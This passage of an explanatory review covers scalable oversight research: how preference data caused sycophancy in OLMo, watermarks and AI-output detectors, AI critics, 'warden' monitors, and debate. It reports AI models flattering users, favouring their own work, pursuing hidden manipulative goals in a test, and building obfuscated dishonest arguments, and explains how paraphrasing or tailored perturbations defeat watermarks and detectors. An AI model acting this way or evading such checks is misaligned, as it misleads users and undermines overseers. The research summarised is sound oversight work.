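where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models would write it. Training on this reward makes the student more like the large model and less like the small one in general, including in how it handles objections. Every pair contributes a little, even if it is about something else entirely.

Blank and colleagues found that 75,000 random pairs from this half of the data were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy. A developer could therefore delete more than 70% of the whole dataset and still have the problem.

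The Alignment Forum post reports a similar failure for habits that OLMo learned from example responses. Whichever method ranked the documents, removing the top 10% did not stop the model from telling users "Your feelings are valid," even though fewer than 0.2% of all documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern." For most of the habits studied, no method beat random removal. Training on coding problems alone reproduced many of the habits, which suggests that the model had already learned them and that almost any training as an assistant would bring them out.

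Researchers disagree about how much preference data contributes to sycophancy overall. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that much of it comes from earlier training, and that the preference stage often has little or no effect on most benchmarks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that people's preferred responses are somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. Blank and colleagues measured only one form of sycophancy, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their results also varied with the data. In Tülu 3, a related model, the original DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy, but replacing its responses with ones from the same two Qwen models more than doubled the rate.

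### Tracing data to the model that wrote it

Knowing which models had written the pairs revealed the cause of OLMo's sycophancy, while reading or ranking the pairs did not. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of models. The ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy. A student trained to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

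Goodfire found something similar in the earlier OLMo 2 data, which came from 20 models. Removing all the data from the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%, compared with 63% for removing the worst individual pairs. Gisler and colleagues also suggest recording where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it, since a trait may be easy to detect in that model even when it is invisible in the text.

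This kind of source tracing works without gradients but requires records of which model wrote each response. Blank and colleagues could not calculate the average sycophancy of the models that wrote the responses in the original Tülu 3 data, because its developers had not specified which model wrote each one.

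## Can a machine-made output be recognized without a record of its origin?

Blank and colleagues could trace OLMo's sycophancy because they knew which models had written much of the training data. Most files that people need to judge come without a record of their origin. Suppose a colleague pastes the heart failure report into an email and attaches a photograph of a crowded ward. The hospital manager can check whether a machine made either one by looking for a mark that the generator was designed to add. If there is none, she can use a *detector*, software that looks for unintended traces of a generator.

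### Signed records

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of tying a C2PA record to its file. A *hard binding* is a hash of the file's exact bytes, so saving a photograph in another format breaks the link even if the picture looks the same. A *soft binding* uses a watermark or a hash of the picture's appearance. It survives such changes, but an attacker may be able to make a different image match it.

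Records are less useful for text. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that text can carry a C2PA record only inside formats such as PDFs and Office documents. The text in the manager's email would therefore have no record, even if the original document had one. Screenshots and some social media sites also strip records from images.

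### How a watermark test works

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive copying and pasting. In an image, it is a pattern of pixel changes too small to see. In text, every word is visible, so the generator has to hide the signal in its choice of words. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026), Google uses its watermark, SynthID, across its commercial AI products.

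One well-known method for text works as follows:

1. Before choosing each token, the generator uses a secret key and the previous token to divide its vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely.
3. A checker with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.

If the two lists are the same size, about half the tokens in any other text will be green by chance. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the checker calculates

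z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would produce a count that high less than once in 50,000 tries. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the share is the same, but chance alone would produce that count about once in 25 tries. The formula treats tokens as independent, so repeated phrases can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

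The checker can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance, which is much harder with accidental traces. But a watermark works only when the generator has several plausible words to choose from. Susser and colleagues note that watermarks are usually weaker in computer code than in stories, because code leaves the generator fewer choices.

Rewriting weakens a watermark. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) tested a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human text. It caught 99.8% of watermarked passages. After one automatic paraphrase it caught 80.7% or 54.6%, depending on the paraphrasing model, and after five rounds it caught fewer than 20%. They also showed that a person could forge the watermark in their own writing, so a positive result does not prove that a machine wrote the text.

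### Why a missing mark proves little

A photograph with no mark may come from an ordinary camera, from a generator that adds no marks, or from one whose mark somebody removed. Providers have little commercial reason to add marks. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because it might reduce use of the product. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used labels like C2PA's.

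Open models are harder to watermark reliably. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the software that adds the watermark, and further training can remove a watermark built into the model. The original developer cannot see or prevent either.

Suppose that half of 100 photographs are machine-made and that 20 of those 50 still carry a readable mark. Of the 80 unmarked photographs, 30 are machine-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a photograph is machine-made from 50% to 37.5%, which is far from showing that it is real.

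### When a record and a watermark disagree

C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI generated an image. An image can therefore carry both a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated and a valid record that lists only editing. Each passes its own check because the software that reads one does not normally check the other.

Nemecek and colleagues wrote a program that compares the two signals, and it correctly classified all 3,500 test images. They had made the images themselves, using a watermark that the program could read, so the test shows only that the contradiction is easy to spot when both signals are readable. The manager would still have to decide which signal to believe. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can also make a genuine photograph look synthetic. They recommend linking the two signals by giving the watermark an identifier that leads to a securely stored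 copy of the signed record.

### A mathematical limit on detectors

Without a mark, a detector has to rely on differences between what people and machines produce. Early text detectors often used *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording, because machine text tended to be more predictable. But some people also write predictably. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing.

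Newer detectors use many more features, but they all have the same theoretical limit. Let P_M(x) and P_H(x) be the probabilities that a machine and a person would produce the text x. The *total variation* between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P_M(x) − P_H(x)|.

It is 0 if both produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. At any setting, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts that it wrongly flags by at most TV. If x is the share of human texts flagged, the share of machine texts caught is therefore at most x + TV, and never more than 1. The area under that line is the highest possible AUROC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that

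AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. If half the texts were machine-made, even the best possible detector would be wrong 40% of the time.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine more than one sample. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of a person's, and nothing else distinguishes them, so TV is again 0.2. A verdict based on one post would be wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote over 25 posts from the same account would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a vote over 101 posts would be wrong about 2% of the time.

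Longer texts can help in the same way, but only if each sample adds independent evidence and some difference remains between machine and human writing. The samples must also all come from the same source, but the manager has only one report, which a person and a machine may have written together.

### How accurate are text detectors now?

The formula does not give the value of TV, which nobody can calculate directly for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models became better at imitating people, but detectors in 2026 still easily recognize ordinary AI prose.

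Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model they simply asked for a judgment, and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The limit above implies that TV for these texts is at least about 0.97. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's developer.

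The same approach can sometimes identify which developer's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the eight other developers tested, no model named the right one more than 35% of the time.

An independent study found a similarly low false-alarm rate but many more misses. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT. An earlier version of Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A rewritten abstract keeps more of the human author's work than one generated from scratch, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

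Other detectors also miss text from some new models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's earlier models and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of 20 later models, these detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. When 23 detectors were run side by side, one for each model, they caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

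As with warnings about claims from memory, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags when few texts are machine-made. In Schnell's example, 1% of essays are machine-made, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the human ones. Only 16% of its flags are correct. If it instead wrongly flagged one human essay in 5,000, which was Pangram's rate on the abstracts, about 98% of its flags would be correct.

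These rates apply only to text written entirely by humans. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and that GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38–49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15. The flags on edited abstracts would be correct if a journal banned all AI editing, but it would be unfair to use them as evidence that the author had not done the work.

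Detectors sometimes label such cases "mixed," and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds that counting this label as AI use raises the false-alarm rate. On essays that predate ChatGPT, Pangram's rate rose sharply, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts.

### How accurate are image and video detectors?

Image detectors look for unusual frequency patterns, missing sensor noise or other signs of how a generator builds a picture. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate when they know the generator and nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision (the share of flagged images that were AI-generated) below 70% on difficult images. The size of the gap is uncertain because the first figure is an informed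 guess and the two figures measure different things.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on the same 79 fake and 21 real images. It used deliberately difficult cases, such as face swaps and real photographs with small AI edits. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
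| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
| Gemini | General-purpose model | 51.9% | 1 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose model | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open-source | 35.4% | 2 of 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | General-purpose model | 89.9% | 21 of 21 |

Ranking the detectors by accuracy alone would be misleading, because a program that called every image fake would score 79%. TruthScan gave fakes higher scores than real images 92% of the time, but its standard cutoff was so high that it missed most fakes. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the benchmark had only 21 real images. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 13%. Deshmukh and colleagues also ran each detector only once, so the benchmark is better for revealing weaknesses than for choosing a product.

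Image detectors are also less accurate on images from newer generators. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 detectors on images from ten generators. The accuracy of the best detector available when each generator came out fell from 99.5% for generators from 2022 to 76% for those from 2026. Changes to the images that were too small to notice but tailored to each detector reduced the accuracy of all 20 to 2% or less.

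Results for video were even weaker. On 50 real and 50 generated videos from social media, the best of three detectors had an AUROC of 0.615.

### Certifying real images or abstaining

Hashmi and colleagues propose a tool that never calls an image fake. It either certifies the image as authentic or abstains:

1. It runs a known generator backward to find an input that would reproduce the suspect image, then runs it forward to make a copy.
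2. It scores how much the copy differs from the original. Generated images are usually easier to copy closely than real photographs.
3. It repeats this with every generator on its list.
4. If any generator makes a close copy, the tool abstains and shows the copy. Otherwise it certifies the image.

If a generator can produce a close copy of an image, somebody could have made the image with that generator. The image may still be real, because a generator can also reproduce some real photographs.

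To set the cutoff for a generator, the researchers score a set of its images and choose a value that at most 1% of them exceed. They set a stricter cutoff using images they altered to fool the tool. The 1% limit holds only for the generators on the list and the kinds of alteration tested, so an image from a private generator could wrongly receive a certificate. Checking an image against each generator takes about 12 seconds, which suits a newsroom or a court better than a social media feed.

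Because the tool is this cautious, it abstains on most images. Hashmi and colleagues scored 3,000 Reddit images using one 2024 generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The cutoff for a 2022 generator would have let 1,116 of them pass, while the cutoffs for newer generators let through 55 to 79. All five cutoffs used the same scores, so the counts differ because the newer cutoffs are stricter, and they don't measure how well each generator could copy the images.

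A certificate is also weaker evidence than the 1% error rate suggests. At Stable Diffusion 3's own cutoff, 61 of the 3,000 images passed, or about 2%. In an equal mix of real photographs and generated images, if real ones passed at that rate and generated ones at the permitted 1%, only two-thirds of the certificates would go to real photographs. The true share could be higher, since some of the Reddit images were probably AI-generated.

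### What EU rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as generated or manipulated. According to Hashmi and colleagues, this duty and a duty to disclose deepfakes have applied since August 2026. Susser and colleagues note that the labeling rules have broad exceptions, for example when a person has reviewed the content. They add that the Act does not specify the mark's technical form, so providers might use watermarks or other methods.

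If providers comply, more AI output will carry a mark. But the rules cannot stop someone from privately running an open model that adds no mark, so the manager still could not assume that an unmarked photograph is real.

### Machine-made does not mean false

Watermarks, signed records and detectors can help establish what made a file, but they don't show whether the 31% is correct. The manager may have reason to check the heart failure report more carefully if she knows that a machine wrote it, particularly one that often invents figures, but the figure could still be right.

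## Can an AI critic find flaws that a reviewer misses?

A detector might identify the heart failure report as machine-written, but the hospital manager would still have to find its mistakes herself. A critic can help if a flaw is easier to recognize than to find, as with the missing comparison group.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compare this to the computer science idea that checking a proposed solution is often easier than finding one. They acknowledge that it doesn't hold for every question. For example, an objection to a plan for solving climate change may raise economic questions that are as hard to judge as the plan.

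### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarize passages and to criticize summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a set of summaries. In half the trials, people also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws, although the largest increase was in minor ones. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone.

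People shown AI critiques might have found more flaws only because they accepted bad objections. To test this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the readers' objections valid with critiques and 73% without, so the critiques barely affected the quality of the objections.

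Even with help, readers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The task was also fairly easy, since people needed at most about ten minutes per summary. Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit may not carry over to harder work.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticism was. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques, the model has information about the answers that its critiques leave out.

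The estimates led to better choices than the critiques for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but to worse choices for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries often contain flaws, and mark a summary down without having found a particular mistake. The low rating therefore doesn't show that the model was withholding a criticism. Still, the manager should not assume that a critic has detected no problem just because it raises no objections. She could also ask it how likely the report is to contain a serious flaw, and read more carefully if the number is high.

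### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them. The researchers then trained CriticGPT further, rewarding the kind of critique that the contractors rated highly.

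CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did poorly mainly because they made fewer comments. Some reviewers also did not know the software libraries involved.

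CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. When it wrote longer critiques, it caught more real bugs but also invented more, so a developer has to balance missed bugs against false alarms. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer, partly because they often deleted its comments.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they showed its critique to a person, who substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to 6% of answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. This comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

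McAleese and colleagues used mostly short code and did not study bugs spread across many lines. A critic that can point to one faulty line may do worse when the problem lies in how several files work together.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A judge may have much less knowledge than the model it is judging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model solve coding and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. In one condition, called consultancy, the judge heard from the strong model only as the answer's author. In the other, the strong model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer.

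The researchers scored the judge's verdicts by *macro-F1*, the average of one score for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each score combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of answers deserving that verdict that received it. A judge that accepts every answer therefore scores poorly. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

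| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
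| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, and the changes in the other two could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt, so the full range of gains is about 7 to 16 points.

In the three pairings that benefited, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3–10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected barely changed. A judge that sees only the author's argument becomes more likely to accept the answer whether or not it is right, and the critic gives the judge a reason to reject it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, since 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same without the later rounds of argument.

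Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only under two conditions:

1. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two pairings that did not benefit, critic and judge were about equally good. It isn't enough that the critic is better at checking answers than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings.
2. The judge must check what the critic says. If the critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through that input. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead, and checked the answer itself far less often than when there was no critic.

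Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In every pairing, the two conditions were also either both met or both unmet, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. Both conditions might just reflect more capable models. The task may matter too, since the critic helped in both logic pairings but in only one of the three coding pairings.

In the pairings that benefited, the judge scored within three points of the critic, about as well as if it had copied the critic's verdicts. Copying is fine when the critic is honest. None of the critics had instructions to mislead, so the experiment does not show whether these judges could resist one that did.

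### Can a weak critic improve a stronger model?

A critic that is weaker than the model it criticizes may still help that model revise. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticize the answer, and the strong model try again. On a test of following instructions, the strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 competition math problems, a critic that could solve 40% by itself helped the strong model solve two more problems, raising its score from 71.7% to 75.0%.

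The researchers did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt instead of the critique. They also tested critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts per question, the model scored 88.0% on the instruction test after revising with these harmful critiques, up from 77.8% for its unrevised answers. On the science questions, its score fell slightly, from 83.8% to 83.3%.

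Jin and colleagues then kept only the critiques that led to a correct revised answer and used them for training. This filter requires an answer key, which an overseer would not have for the problems where oversight is hardest.

### Blind spots and bias

In each of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the same model wrote the answer and criticized it. When the critic was wrong, it had usually accepted a bad answer rather than objected to a good one. A *shared blind spot* would have this effect, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake would also keep the critic from seeing it. But a critic from an unrelated model can also miss a mistake when the problem is hard. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare models criticizing their own answers with equally good critics from other models.

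Adding more critics helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose each critic misses 20% of flaws. If three critics make independent mistakes, all three will miss a given flaw with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they are copies that always miss the same flaws, the probability is still 20%, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first critic's verdict.

A model used as a judge may also favor its own work, a bias found in a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that Elasky and colleagues cite. The model's own work may be the weaker choice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. If the manager asked a model to choose between its own report and a better one by a hospital analyst, the model might recommend its own.

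### How well do models judge research?

The missing comparison group is a flaw in study design. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize such flaws. They took experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a language model add one flaw to a copy of each design, such as letting a method use test data during training. The typical change affected only 2% of the text.

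Models had to pick the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs, and received credit only if they picked it in both orders of presentation. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did best, at 78–79%, though Fable 5's score uses Opus 5's answers for the 7.8% of pairs that Fable 5 declined to judge. Order strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

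The manager has only one report, so a second test, in which the models scored each design separately, is closer to her situation. The best model, Opus 5, scored the original higher than the flawed copy 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models often identified the flaw but treated it as acceptable, for instance because the practice was common or the design described it openly. A model might rate the hospital report favorably for disclosing that it used the previous year's admissions because no other records were available, although the comparison still could not show cause. Accuracy improved when Ebadian and colleagues told models that one of the designs was flawed. The manager may therefore get a better critique by asking for the most serious flaw than by asking whether the report is sound.

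These scores may understate the models' ability, because the researchers removed pairs that some models found easy. The researchers also estimate, from reviews by people with graduate training, that only 86% of the pairs are valid, so even a perfect judge would lose some points. On the other hand, a real report can have several flaws, and it doesn't come with a sound version for comparison.

Choosing which research is worth doing seems even harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident in the scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's preference 60% of the time, but it scored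 only 48% at low reasoning effort. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Baig and colleagues estimate that a second expert would share the first expert's preference 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first. The labels are opinions, not measures of how the research turned out, and before discussion and filtering the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The models scored poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

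Judging research is also a different skill from designing it, and Ebadian and colleagues note that a model can be better at either one. They did not test whether models avoid the same flaws in their own designs.

### Warnings during a conversation

A critic can also watch a conversation and warn the user. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people, who made decisions such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Each person consulted an AI assistant that was either honest or had a hidden goal, such as steering the person toward a fund with high fees. For some people, a second model, the *warden*, read the conversation and sent them private advice when it suspected manipulation. The warden could not block messages or see the assistant's private reasoning.

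The manipulative assistant achieved its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was an older, weaker model than the assistant. It was least effective in the hiring task, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the investment task, it sometimes treated sound advice to maximize expected returns as a sign of manipulation.

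Whether the protection is worth this cost depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the study, the warden would prevent 3 or 4 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If both mistakes are equally costly, it does more good than harm only when the manipulative share exceeds

8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%.

This probably overstates the harm from warning people about an honest assistant. When the honest assistant asked for access to a folder, for example, people who received a warning usually offered it specific files instead of refusing. A warden could also be worthwhile at a much lower rate of manipulation if a bad decision would do great harm, as when an assistant seeks access to a hospital's patient records.

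## Does a debate between AI systems help a weaker judge?

A critic's objection to the heart failure report can be wrong, and the hospital manager may find it as hard to judge as the report. In a debate, the other side answers the objection and the critic replies, until they reach a disagreement simple enough for her to settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people judging them.

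In the debate game, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. One example question is where to go on vacation. The first system suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, the second system wins. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the debate covers only the point in dispute.

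### One path through a large argument

Suppose a study counted the heart failure admissions in 1,048,576 patient records. One AI system, Alice, defends the total, and another, Bob, says it is wrong. A manager cannot count the records herself, so she asks Alice for a separate count for each half of them. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, twenty of these choices lead to a single record, which the manager can read. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

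If Alice's total is correct and she keeps giving correct counts, Bob cannot reach a record that proves her wrong. If her total is wrong, Bob wins as long as he always picks a half whose count is wrong.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how far this idea could go. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. When one AI system proposes a solution and H checks it, H can settle the problems in the class NP. With a reply from a second system, Alice can win if

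∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has a statement x that convinces H whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all." If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

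The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that H makes no mistakes at the end. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy. For real debates, they relied on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which only experiments can test.

In their own small experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. It was only 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the program made any mistake. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made the task easier than judging an argument in words.

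### An error that neither side can find

In the counting example, Bob can count the records himself, so he always knows which half is wrong. But when Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In *Debate update*, they called this an *obfuscated argument*.

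They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing in two steps that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but not which one. If she could always tell, she could find a factor by repeating the question with different values of X, and factoring the number is far harder than showing that it has factors.

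A judge could learn to distrust this trick, but the dishonest physics arguments looked much like honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. If ten such claims each have an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither debater knows where.

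Suppose an argument that the heart failure treatment works has 1,000 steps, and a mistake in any of them would invalidate it. If only one step is wrong, checking 20 at random would miss it 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require checking 950. An honest opponent can say only that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about an argument with no errors, so the manager couldn't tell which arguments are flawed.

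She also can't solve the problem by insisting that debaters give their real reasons. A cardiologist might know from experience that the 31% is implausible, but need a very long argument to justify this to someone without that experience. Barnes and Christiano expected AI systems to have the same difficulty.

They did find ways to counter some other tactics. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suits it. They dealt with this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued, and show the judge any contradiction.

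### Guarantees for debaters with limited computing power

Later theory drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) covers problems that a debater can work through in a manageable number of steps, each simple enough for a person to judge. An honest debater then needs only polynomial computing time, and the judge checks only a small part of the work. The side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even against an opponent with far more computing power.

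The condition excludes many problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation may be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. The debaters would then have to split the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a method for addressing some of these problems. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, so it does not have to identify the false one. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the breakdown is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims do not change the answer to the main one.

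This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on how the prover cheats. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, each debater has one honest strategy that works whatever the other does.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of exposing a false statement, without knowing in advance where the errors are.

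If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance might be as low as 2%. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show this.

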